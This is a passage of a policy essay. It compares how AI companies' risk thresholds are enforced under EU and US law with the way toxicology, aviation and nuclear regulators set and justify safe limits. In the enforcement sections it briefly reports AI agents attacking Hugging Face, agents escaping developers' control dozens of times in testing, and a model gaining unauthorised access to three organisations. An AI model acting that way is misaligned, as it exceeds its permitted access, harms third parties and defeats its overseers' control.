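The Code's safety chapter comes closer than any of the state laws to requiring companies to justify their thresholds. For each systemic risk, a company normally has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must describe and justify how it uses those tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it must allow a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company has to hold the model back or add safeguards until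 it is.

The company then sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would stop holding. Stating those conditions is almost the same as saying what observation would prove the reasoning wrong, the test that no company's biological threshold passed. OpenAI confirms that it documents such conditions, but it doesn't list them in the Frontier Governance Framework, which is also its public summary under the Code. The AI Office may therefore have good explanations that the public hasn't seen.

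The Code also requires a company to have independent outside evaluators test its model for systemic risk. The company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The company chooses the evaluators, who help establish whether a model has reached a tier. The Code doesn't require them to assess whether the tier is set at the right level.

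The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, gain access to a model for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes. It can also restrict or recall a model. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for one violation. If the Commission considered a company's threshold far too permissive, it could order stronger safeguards for the model without having to argue about the wording of the policy.

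### How far has the AI Office gone?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies had received requests by early September. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

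The Commission also questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. It had decided that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, adds that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One likely obstacle is the Act's exemption for research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, since the OpenAI agents ran on experimental models. If that exemption holds, Europe's strongest powers would be most limited during development, when some of the most worrying incidents have happened.

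In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how they had changed their risk assessments since the incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. Without that capacity, the Commission would rely on a company's own account of a model when deciding whether to recall it.

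### Suing over what a company did

California's biggest case so far doesn't depend on the risk thresholds. In mid-November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, announcing the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims.

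These older laws can do things that SB 53 can't. A claim of misleading the public still depends on what OpenAI promised, but a nuisance claim depends on whether the company's conduct endangered people. Bonta is also asking for an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models. A judge might then have to decide what counts as adequate containment. That decision would only concern safeguards, so OpenAI could still set its capability thresholds wherever it liked.

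The case also shows how hard it can be for a government to get evidence. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and complains that it received mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

### Investors can sue too

Under US law, a company that sells shares to the public must not make a materially untrue statement in its prospectus or leave out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. If it does, investors who bought the shares can sue the company for their losses without proving that it meant to deceive them. Members of the public cannot bring a suit like this under SB 53.

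If a company stated in a prospectus that its models were below a threshold, but said in an internal report that they were plausibly above it, an investor could argue that the omission was misleading. The case might be difficult, because a judgement about a threshold is partly an opinion. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong, although leaving out important facts about its basis can still mislead.

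Securities law protects people from bad investments, but not from other harms, such as a pandemic. If a company's shares rise after it crosses a dangerous threshold, its investors have lost nothing and have no claim. A company can also meet its obligations under securities law by warning that its thresholds might be wrong, without improving them.

### The White House Accord and Congress

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord is voluntary and not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence,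 Safety Promises*). Until it does, a company that breaks its pledge will probably face, at most, a claim that it deceived its customers.

On 24 September, Senators Schatz and Warner introduced a federal bill that would go further, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A five-day violation could then cost more than California's maximum penalty. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

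Federal law could also remove existing state requirements. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks. SB 53 includes a clause stating that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### What can an affected person do?

In California, the city resident who thinks a 0.1-point yearly risk to the water supply is too high can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only after something has gone wrong. The definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, so even the Hugging Face attack might not qualify. The office must review reports from companies but can choose whether to review those from the public. The resident can also write to the Attorney General, but may never learn whether anyone looked into the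 complaint.

Employees have stronger rights. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients, so it wouldn't obviously protect a researcher who talks to METR.

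In the EU, anyone with grounds to think that a company has infringed the AI Act can use the AI Office's complaint tool, but only for AI systems that the office supervises directly, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. Complainants must identify themselves so that the office can assess their standing (PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*). The duty to assess systemic risk applies to the underlying model, and businesses that build their own products on a model can complain about it through a different channel, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Such a business can formally complain that the model's provider has neglected a catastrophic risk, but the people whom the catastrophe would harm can't use this channel. Pingen's *Commission Launches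 AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) describes a separate tool that lets people who work with a provider report it anonymously.

People who have already been harmed can sue under ordinary law, but this does little to address a risk that has not yet caused harm. The public's best chance to contest a threshold may be in New York, where state agencies normally have to invite public comment on the rules they propose. If the new office decides that its powers cover thresholds, a member of the public could object to a proposed threshold before it took effect, and the office would have to read the objection.

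## How does toxicology set and defend a safe limit?

Toxicologists have been turning experiments into official limits since the 1950s. They start from a dose that did little or no harm in a study, then divide it by safety factors to get a dose that people can take in every day. Publishing each step lets critics show which one is wrong and how much the error matters. Without that scrutiny, a limit can stay far too high for decades, as happened with some workplace chemicals.

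### From an experiment to a daily dose

Suppose a company wants to put a new sweetener in drinks. Researchers divide rats into groups and feed each group a different daily dose for several months, while a control group gets none. They measure the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) so they can apply results from a small animal to a large one. The *dose-response curve* relates the dose to the harm it does.

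In this invented study, the rats on 3 or 10 mg/kg a day look as healthy as the controls, but a third of those on 30 mg/kg have damaged livers. The highest dose at which the researchers see no harm, 10 mg/kg, is the *no-observed-adverse-effect level*. Toxicologists then divide it by *uncertainty factors*. One factor of 10 allows for humans being more sensitive than rats, and another for some people being more sensitive than others:

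10 mg/kg ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.1 mg/kg a day.

A person who weighs 60 kg could therefore have 6 mg of the sweetener every day. For a food additive, this limit is called an *acceptable daily intake*, and the US Environmental Protection Agency calls its version a *reference dose*. For a contaminant, the usual term is *tolerable daily intake*. The European Food Safety Authority's *Bisphenol A in food is a health risk* defines this as an amount that people can consume over a lifetime without "an appreciable risk to health". The definition doesn't quantify an appreciable risk, so the limit has no stated probability of harm, much like an AI company's capability threshold.

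The hundredfold margin seems to be older than the usual reasons for it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed dividing by 100 in 1954, and toxicologists now often explain the number as a factor of ten for differences between animals and people, times another ten for differences among people. The margin is also smaller than it sounds. If people are ten times as sensitive as rats, and one person is ten times as sensitive as the average, that person has no margin left.

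Toxicologists can replace part of a factor when they have better data. They often split the factor for species into 4, for differences in how the body absorbs and clears a chemical, and 2.5, for differences in how strongly tissues react to it. If measurements showed that people clear the sweetener exactly as rats do, the 4 would become 1 and the limit would rise to 0.4 mg/kg. Toxicologists can also add a factor when important studies are missing.

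### How much does "no effect" prove?

If none of 10 rats falls ill, the dose may still be quite dangerous. When the true chance of harm is *p*, the chance that all *n* animals escape it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest risk that the study fails to rule out with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If none of the 10 animals in a test is harmed, the true risk could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. With 50 animals, it could be as high as about 6%. Researchers would need to see no harm in about 300 animals to rule out a risk of 1%.

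Basing a safe limit on the no-effect level gives a company a bad incentive to run small studies. A small study is more likely to miss an effect, so it tends to produce a higher no-effect level and a looser limit.

The no-effect level also has to be one of the doses the researchers tested. COT (2026), a statement by the UK committee that advises on toxic chemicals in food, describes an experiment by Srivastava and Gupta on bisphenol A, a chemical used to make plastics. They gave rats 50, 500 or 1,000 micrograms per kilogram (µg/kg) a day, and found a lower sperm count at 500 but not at 50. The no-effect level was therefore 50, although sperm counts might not have started to fall until a dose of 400.

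The *benchmark dose* deals with both problems. Toxicologists first choose a size of effect, such as harm to an extra 10% of animals. They fit a curve to the results from all the doses and use it to find the dose that would cause that effect. To allow for chance, they usually start from the lower end of the confidence interval around this dose and apply the uncertainty factors as before.

For example, suppose that a chemical harms no untreated rats and follows the simple curve

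share harmed = 1 − e^(−*b* × dose),

where *b* measures how toxic it is. If 10 of 50 rats fall ill at 20 mg/kg, the best estimate of the dose that harms 10% is 9.4 mg/kg, and the lower end of its interval is about 5.5. If the researchers use only 10 rats and 2 fall ill, the best estimate is the same, but the lower end drops to about 3. The smaller study now leads to a stricter limit, so a company that wants a higher limit has a reason to pay for more rats.

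Someone still has to choose the size of the effect. EFSA used a 10% change in kidney weight in 2015. In 2023 it used a 40% change in the number of a type of immune cell, because that number varies a good deal among healthy people. A better curve also can't show whether a change in immune cells is harmful.

### Benzene and the burden of proof

Dividing by 100 makes sense only if a chemical is harmless below some dose. Many scientists doubt that chemicals that cause cancer have such a dose. In the 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) presumed that no exposure to these chemicals was safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, and set the lowest limits that industry could feasibly meet. On this basis it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm in 1978.

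US agencies make most rules of this kind by *notice and comment*. The agency publishes a proposal, anyone can respond, and the agency has to explain its final decision. People or companies affected by the rule can then ask a court to review it. Judges check whether the agency's evidence and reasons support the rule and whether the law allows it. They don't normally run their own scientific inquiry.

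Companies and unions could therefore see OSHA's case and argue with it. The case had some weak points. OSHA had issued an emergency limit partly because a government study appeared to link leukaemia to exposures of 0–15 ppm, but it later acknowledged that the study did not show benzene causing leukaemia below 25 ppm. OSHA had also invited comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not on whether workers were in danger at 10 ppm.

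The best evidence of danger at low exposures to benzene came from Dow Chemical, which found three deaths from leukaemia among 594 workers when it expected 0.2. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths in only about one such group in 900. But the three workers had probably been exposed to other carcinogens in earlier jobs, and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher benzene exposures.

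The American Petroleum Institute and other industry groups challenged the limit and won. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted against the limit. Justice Stevens's lead opinion held that a safe workplace didn't have to be free of all risk, and that OSHA had to find a "significant risk" at the existing limit before lowering it. In a part of the opinion supported by only three justices, including himself, Stevens added that OSHA had to show that such a risk was more likely than not. This requirement is close to the reverse of the rule-out standard that AI companies have applied to some of their models.

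Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He wrote that the significance requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA could choose its own figure between those two odds, and could rely on cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

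OSHA might have met this test using its opponents' numbers. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. That is a yearly risk of 1 in 90,000, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year working life. Many of those workers breathed far less than the 10 ppm limit, so the risk at the limit would have been higher. But OSHA rejected the estimate, insisted that nobody could calculate the benefits precisely, and never made the finding the Court wanted.

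The four dissenting justices objected that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA did not reissue the 1 ppm benzene limit until 1987, nine years after its first attempt, this time with estimates of how many deaths it would prevent.

A regulator may be unable to prove a significant risk if nobody has collected the data. In 1985 medical experts unanimously recommended health checks for workers in cottonseed mills, partly to collect the evidence needed to assess the risk accurately. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, OSHA's parent department applied the benzene decision and found too little evidence that workers faced a significant risk that lower exposure limits would substantially reduce. Under such a burden of proof, an industry can benefit from not studying its own workers. However, when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a limit on cotton dust in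 1981, it ruled that OSHA did not also have to weigh the costs of such limits against their benefits.

### When companies supplied the evidence

Most US workplace limits came from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), which is a private association despite its name. ACGIH has published lists of *threshold limit values* since 1946. Each value is a concentration in air at which ACGIH believes nearly all workers can work day after day without harm. OSHA adopted almost the whole 1968 list as binding law under a one-time provision for existing standards, and many other countries copied the values.

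*Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) examined the reasons ACGIH had published for each value. ACGIH had relied heavily on unpublished information from companies for 104 of its nearly 600 chemicals, and on that information alone for 15 of the 104. Employees of Dow and DuPont had primary responsibility for the values for their own companies' products.

Outsiders mostly couldn't check this information. When New Jersey's health department asked 17 companies for it, only nine sent documents or comments. Castleman and Ziem found written copies of far less than half of the material, some of which had reached the committee by telephone. ACGIH also refused to let them see the committee's minutes.

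The documents Castleman and Ziem did find raised doubts about ACGIH's evidence. ACGIH had cited years of experience in the rubber industry as evidence that zinc stearate dust was harmless, but the company behind the claim admitted that nobody had done an organised study of workers. For another chemical, ACGIH reported that none of the six rats in a DuPont study had died, but didn't mention that the testicles of all six had shrunk. Castleman and Ziem couldn't tell whether DuPont had told the committee about the shrinkage.

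Hervey Elkins, a committee member, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended values much higher than the levels at which their own plants took action. Companies had a reason to do this, since a high value could lower the cost of regulation and help them defend against lawsuits from sick workers. But the committee was in a difficult position, because before the 1970s companies had most of the data on their chemicals and no duty to share it. Its longtime chairman, Herbert Stokinger, had publicly called their contributions "pathetic".

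*But They Are Not Thresholds* (Roach and Rappaport, 1990) tested ACGIH's values against the published human studies that ACGIH had cited. In the studies behind the 1986 list, 14% of people exposed at or below the value had suffered some effect. ACGIH had set a value of 50 ppm for butyl alcohol and cited a study in which all ten volunteers had pronounced throat irritation at that concentration.

The 14% may not be typical, because about half of the affected people came from one large group exposed to quartz dust and many of the other groups were tiny. It is more telling that the values correlated strongly with the exposures researchers had measured in workplaces and experiments, while exposure relative to the value poorly predicted who suffered harm. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the values based on industrial experience reflected what companies thought they could achieve.

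Stokinger, one of the standard-setters, defended the values in 1988, writing that in more than 40 years there had been no case of serious harm when exposures stayed at or below them. Ernest Mastromatteo, the committee's chairman at the time, said the values rested on published science and concerned health, though they might not protect unusually susceptible workers. Roach and Rappaport replied that ACGIH had lowered its value for vinyl chloride from 500 ppm to 5 ppm, and asked whether the old value had protected nearly everyone.

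Stokinger's claim is hard to reconcile with the history of the asbestos limit. ACGIH kept its asbestos limit unchanged from 1946 to 1970, although by 1964 nearly half of asbestos insulation workers were dying from asbestosis or occupational cancer, at average exposures of the same order as the limit. Egilman and Reinert argue in *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value* that people knew the limit was inadequate when it was first proposed.

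After the criticism, ACGIH removed the references to unpublished company data, which made company influence harder to see without necessarily reducing it. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, found that for 85% of the chemicals whose documentation ACGIH revised in 1991, nobody had reviewed the limit itself in the previous five years. Committee members still didn't have to disclose their consulting income, even to ACGIH.

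ACGIH's written rules are now stricter. Its committee manual (ACGIH, 2021) calls for an unbiased process and for peer-reviewed evidence "whenever possible", and its *Conflict of Interest Policy* describes internal and external review.

The criticism had less effect on the law. In 1989 OSHA adopted new ACGIH values for about 350 chemicals in a single rule. A federal court overturned the rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each chemical, as the benzene decision required. The ruling kept OSHA from adopting a private list wholesale, but it also left many of the 1968 values in force, and these were often even higher than the 1989 ones.

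### How bisphenol A's limit fell 20,000-fold

Bisphenol A (BPA) can pass into food from plastic containers and can linings. EFSA set a temporary limit for it in 2015, then replaced it on 19 April 2023 with one 20,000 times lower. BeverageDaily's *‘Bisphenol A in food is a health risk’* (2023) reports that on the same day Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's new one.

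COT explains how the agencies reached their results. All the doses below are daily and per kilogram of body weight.

| Step | EFSA, 2015 | EFSA, 2023 | BfR, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Changed kidney weight in mice | More of one type of immune cell in mice | Lower sperm count in rats |
| Starting dose | 8,960 µg | 0.53 µg | 26 µg in one study, 50 µg in another |
| Conversion to a human dose | × 0.068 | × 0.0155 | A range, from × 0.2 to × 1.55 |
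| Uncertainty | ÷ 150 | ÷ 50 | Ranges of values in place of single factors |
| Limit | 4 µg | 0.0002 µg | 0.2 µg |

EFSA's limit was much lower in 2023 than in 2015 because EFSA based it on immune cells called Th17 cells instead of kidneys, which made the starting dose about 17,000 times lower. The table shows that the drop didn't come from greater caution about uncertainty, since EFSA divided the starting dose by a smaller number in 2023 than in 2015. A critic who rejects the switch to Th17 cells therefore has no reason to accept the new limit.

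According to Science Media Centre Spain (2023), EFSA had 800 new studies to consider, and the governments of seven countries had appointed some of the experts. Th17 cells help cause inflammation and play a part in diseases such as psoriasis and asthma. EFSA accepted that no study had traced the whole path from BPA through these cells to a disease, but thought the evidence as a whole made a link likely enough to act on.

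EFSA held a public consultation on its draft BPA limit from December 2021 to February 2022, where anyone could object, and published its answers to the comments. *EFSA Significantly Lowers Tolerable Daily Intake of BPA; BfR Disagrees* gives the draft limit as 0.04 nanograms per kilogram (ng/kg), so the final limit of 0.2 ng/kg was five times higher.

Other public agencies had an additional right. EU law requires EFSA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to try to resolve a serious scientific disagreement and, if they fail, to publish a joint account. In their joint account of the BPA dispute, EMA (2023) did not dispute that BPA had increased Th17 cells in mice, but wanted direct evidence that this increase led to disease. It noted that a large US research programme had found no harm to the immune system at low doses. EFSA replied that the programme had not covered Th17 cells in mice.

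BfR also questioned whether the change in mice was harmful or relevant to humans, and set out its differences with EFSA in a similar joint document. It used sperm counts to set its own limit, with a range of plausible values for each uncertainty. This let BfR state that the limit was meant to protect 99% of the population with 95% confidence. A critic can argue that 99% is too low, which is a more definite objection than they could make to a factor of 10 for "sensitive people".

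Some scientists sided with EFSA. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (2023), a commentary in an endocrinology journal, emphasised that EFSA had followed a protocol it set in advance and had considered academic studies as well as those that follow official test guidelines. Setting a protocol in advance makes it harder to pick evidence that suits a conclusion. But COT complained that EFSA's protocol had largely restricted it to studies from a particular period, and that EFSA hadn't shown clearly how it combined the evidence.

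The dissenters seem to have the stronger scientific argument, because nobody has shown that the change in immune cells leads to illness at doses similar to those people get from food. EFSA could still reasonably say that waiting for such proof would expose people in the meantime. How much evidence a regulator should demand before acting is partly a value judgement, and EMA, unlike EFSA, must also consider what patients would lose if a medicine became unavailable.

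Governments and agencies have since reached different conclusions. In January 2025 the EU began banning BPA in materials that touch food, giving most companies 18 months to comply. The FDA reviewed four studies in 2024 and saw no reason to change its position that existing exposures were safe. In June 2026 COT adopted BfR's limit for the UK, calling it highly but not excessively cautious. COT chose not to do a full assessment of its own because it would have taken too long, but it searched for newer studies and found nothing that changed its view.

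Whether people are eating too much BPA depends on which of these agencies is right. EFSA (2023) put people's intake at 100 to 1,000 times its new limit, or roughly 20 to 200 ng/kg a day. BfR's limit is 200 ng/kg, so the same intake would be below or roughly at that limit. EFSA's estimate relies on data from 2008 to 2012, and both BfR and COT have called for new measurements of BPA in food.

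## How does engineering decide how much risk is tolerable?

Toxicologists usually look for a dose that does no harm, but engineers can't build an aircraft or a reactor that has no chance of failing, so they have to decide what rate of disaster is tolerable. Aviation regulators based their limit on accident rates. British safety regulators compared industrial risks with risks that people already lived with, and US nuclear regulators chose a small fraction of the everyday risk of death. Each limit contains a value judgement, and each regulator published enough of its reasoning for critics to identify that judgement.

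### One in a billion

Aviation regulators call a fault or combination of faults a *catastrophic failure condition* if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces this number back to Concorde.

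In the 1960s, British regulators put the chance of a severe accident at about 1 in a million per flight hour. They estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, and reasoned that systems on the new aircraft should do no worse. This gave a limit of one severe accident in 10 million hours for all the systems together. To check that limit directly, a manufacturer would have had to add up the chances of every dangerous fault on the aircraft. The regulators made the task easier by assuming that there were 100 catastrophic failure conditions and giving each an equal share:

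(1 in 1,000,000) × (1 in 10) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

A critic could check the accident rate and the systems' share of it against accident reports. Deciding that a new aircraft could be as dangerous as existing ones was a value judgement. The assumption of 100 catastrophic failure conditions was a convenience, and the European version of the guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, calls it arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions and each only just met the limit, its systems alone would cause a severe accident every million hours.

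Regulators have kept the limit although flying has become much safer. If they repeated the calculation with an accident rate of 1 in 10 million hours, the limit would be 1 in 10 billion. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe's regulator also plans to apply the existing limit to electric air taxis, though the figure of 100 used to calculate it was a guess about large aircraft. The FAA's reason for keeping the limit is that aircraft designed to meet it have proved acceptably safe in service, which is a decent reason in an industry that flies tens of millions of hours a year.

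Nobody can test a part long enough to show that it meets the limit, because a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If two independent parts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. But if 1% of the first part's failures have a cause that also destroys the second, such as a fire, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the limit.

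Such calculations can be badly wrong, so the FAA doesn't rely on them alone. It normally requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It also won't accept a calculated probability of 1 in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Less serious failures may happen more often:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Approximate limit per flight hour |
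|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope, or a few people die | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

A manufacturer therefore has to decide how bad a failure would be before it knows which limit applies.

### How Sizewell B made a regulator explain itself

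In the early 1980s, Britain's state electricity company wanted to build a reactor called Sizewell B on the Suffolk coast. The government held a public inquiry, at which objectors could question witnesses from the company and the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, concluded in 1986 that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation. He recommended that the HSE publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable, so that Parliament, experts and the public could respond.

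HSE published its reasoning in 1988, and later published all the comments it received. A second inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, examined the document closely. The revised version, HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), gives these levels for a person's yearly risk of death:

| Level | Yearly risk of death | HSE's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most a worker should face | 1 in 1,000 | About the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
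| Most a member of the public should face from one large plant | 1 in 10,000 | Ten times lower than for workers, and similar to the risk of dying in traffic |
| Broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | Similar to the risk of electrocution at home, which doesn't change how people behave |

HSE distinguishes a *tolerable* risk from an acceptable one. People put up with a tolerable risk to get some benefit, and expect somebody to keep it under review and reduce it where possible.

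The reasons are clear but easy to dispute. A worker who spent 40 years at the upper limit would have about a 4% chance of dying because of the job. That miners put up with such a risk doesn't show that they should have had to, especially if there was little other work nearby. HSE also gives no calculation for making the public's limit ten times lower than the workers', rather than five or fifty.

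Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, disputed the limits and wanted 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the most that any industry could impose, but adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear power stations because they could achieve it. Barnes also proposed an average of 1 in 5,000 for a plant's workers. HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability, explaining that a company's average would depend on whom it counted. For example, a plant where 100 people each face a risk of 1 in 1,000 could bring its average down to 1 in 5,000 by including 400 office staff who face almost none.

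HSE found it harder to decide how much risk was tolerable from accidents that could harm a whole region, and compared them with other disasters that Britain had decided to guard against. The designers of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding, had to keep the yearly chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE suggested that this was perhaps the highest chance of a major disaster that people would tolerate, and that they might reasonably demand better from nuclear power, which they could choose to do without. In 1988 HSE had also proposed a limit on the combined risk from all the reactors in a future programme. It dropped the proposal in 1992, partly because nobody knew how risky future designs would be.

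HSE concluded that Parliament and the public, not the regulator, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. It later extended the framework to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, after receiving more than 150 responses to a draft.

### What does "reasonably practicable" require?

Under British law, employers must keep risks below the upper limit and also reduce them until they are *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). HSE takes this to mean that an employer must pay for a safety measure unless the cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Inspectors needn't ask for further reductions once a risk is below the broadly acceptable level.

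Suppose that 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of being killed by it. A new valve would halve the risk. Over 40 years it would prevent

1,000 × (1 in 20,000) × 40 = 2 deaths.

If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £4 million. Near the upper limit, regulators have in practice expected companies to spend up to about ten times the benefit, so this company would have to buy the valve even if it cost £40 million. If each neighbour's risk were 2 in a million, halving it would be worth only £80,000, and regulators would expect the company to spend only about that much.

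This duty has an advantage over a fixed limit, because an employer can't stop looking for improvements as soon as it meets a set standard. The employer also has the burden of showing that a further measure isn't worthwhile. But the word "reasonably" leaves a lot to the judgment of the people applying it.

Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report for the prime minister, argues that British nuclear regulation has become far too strict. One of the examples concerns the radiation dose that the nuclear regulator treats as broadly acceptable for people outside a plant. The regulator starts from a 1 in a million risk of death and assumes that each sievert, a unit of radiation dose, adds 5% to a person's risk:

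0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

The average person in the UK receives more than a hundred times this dose each year. Fingleton objects that the 5% figure is very uncertain at such low doses. Defenders of the dose level reply that it only tells inspectors when to stop asking for improvements. According to Fingleton, companies and regulators treat it as a target anyway. One developer added expensive air filters to a reactor design to cut the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. In 2006, the regulator lowered some of its targets because the industry's doses had fallen, although estimates of the danger had hardly changed.

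That last point is a weakness in the system, because if good performance leads to a stricter target, the target reflects what companies can achieve rather than what people need for their safety. The workplace chemical limits had a similar flaw, though it made them too loose. Fingleton's conclusions also deserve some caution, since the taskforce's brief was to speed up nuclear projects and it took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. But anyone can check the argument about dose because the regulator published the steps.

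Fingleton also thinks the government should define tolerable risk, because this requires judging how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear power. Fingleton's report recommends replacing "gross disproportion" with a test of what is proportionate. The courts have disagreed about the phrase, and in 2011 Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called it an unjustified addition to the law.

In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), the UK Government promised an independent panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the framework, without reducing protection. The panel's report was due by June 2026, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the clarification of the risk definitions was more than 90 days late by 30 September. Meanwhile,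 the regulator asked the public to comment on its revised safety principles, which it expected to finish in December (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future*, 2026).

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed ending a similar duty, a 50-year-old rule that makes companies keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already below the legal limits. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes the radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey, who thought the idea behind the rule was fair but said that it had forced companies into ever stricter measures.

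### The risk estimate that the NRC disowned

In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first thorough attempt to calculate the risk from nuclear power stations. A team led by Norman Rasmussen traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core, estimated how likely each failure was, and multiplied the probabilities. They put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In a widely read summary, they compared the risk from 100 reactors with other dangers and found that a reactor accident was about as likely to kill 100 people as a meteorite was.

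The comparison was misleading because it counted only people who would die soon after an accident. Most deaths from a nuclear accident would come from cancer, years later.

After criticism in Congress, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the method and recommended using it more widely. But it couldn't tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, and it found that the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty. The study's team had too little data on some failures, and had struggled to account for human behaviour and for single causes that disable several safety systems at once.

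Uncertainty grows quickly when engineers multiply estimated probabilities. Suppose an accident requires three failures, and the estimated probability of each could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the estimated probability of the accident could be wrong by a factor of about 50. If the engineers were too optimistic about all three failures for the same reason, it could be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

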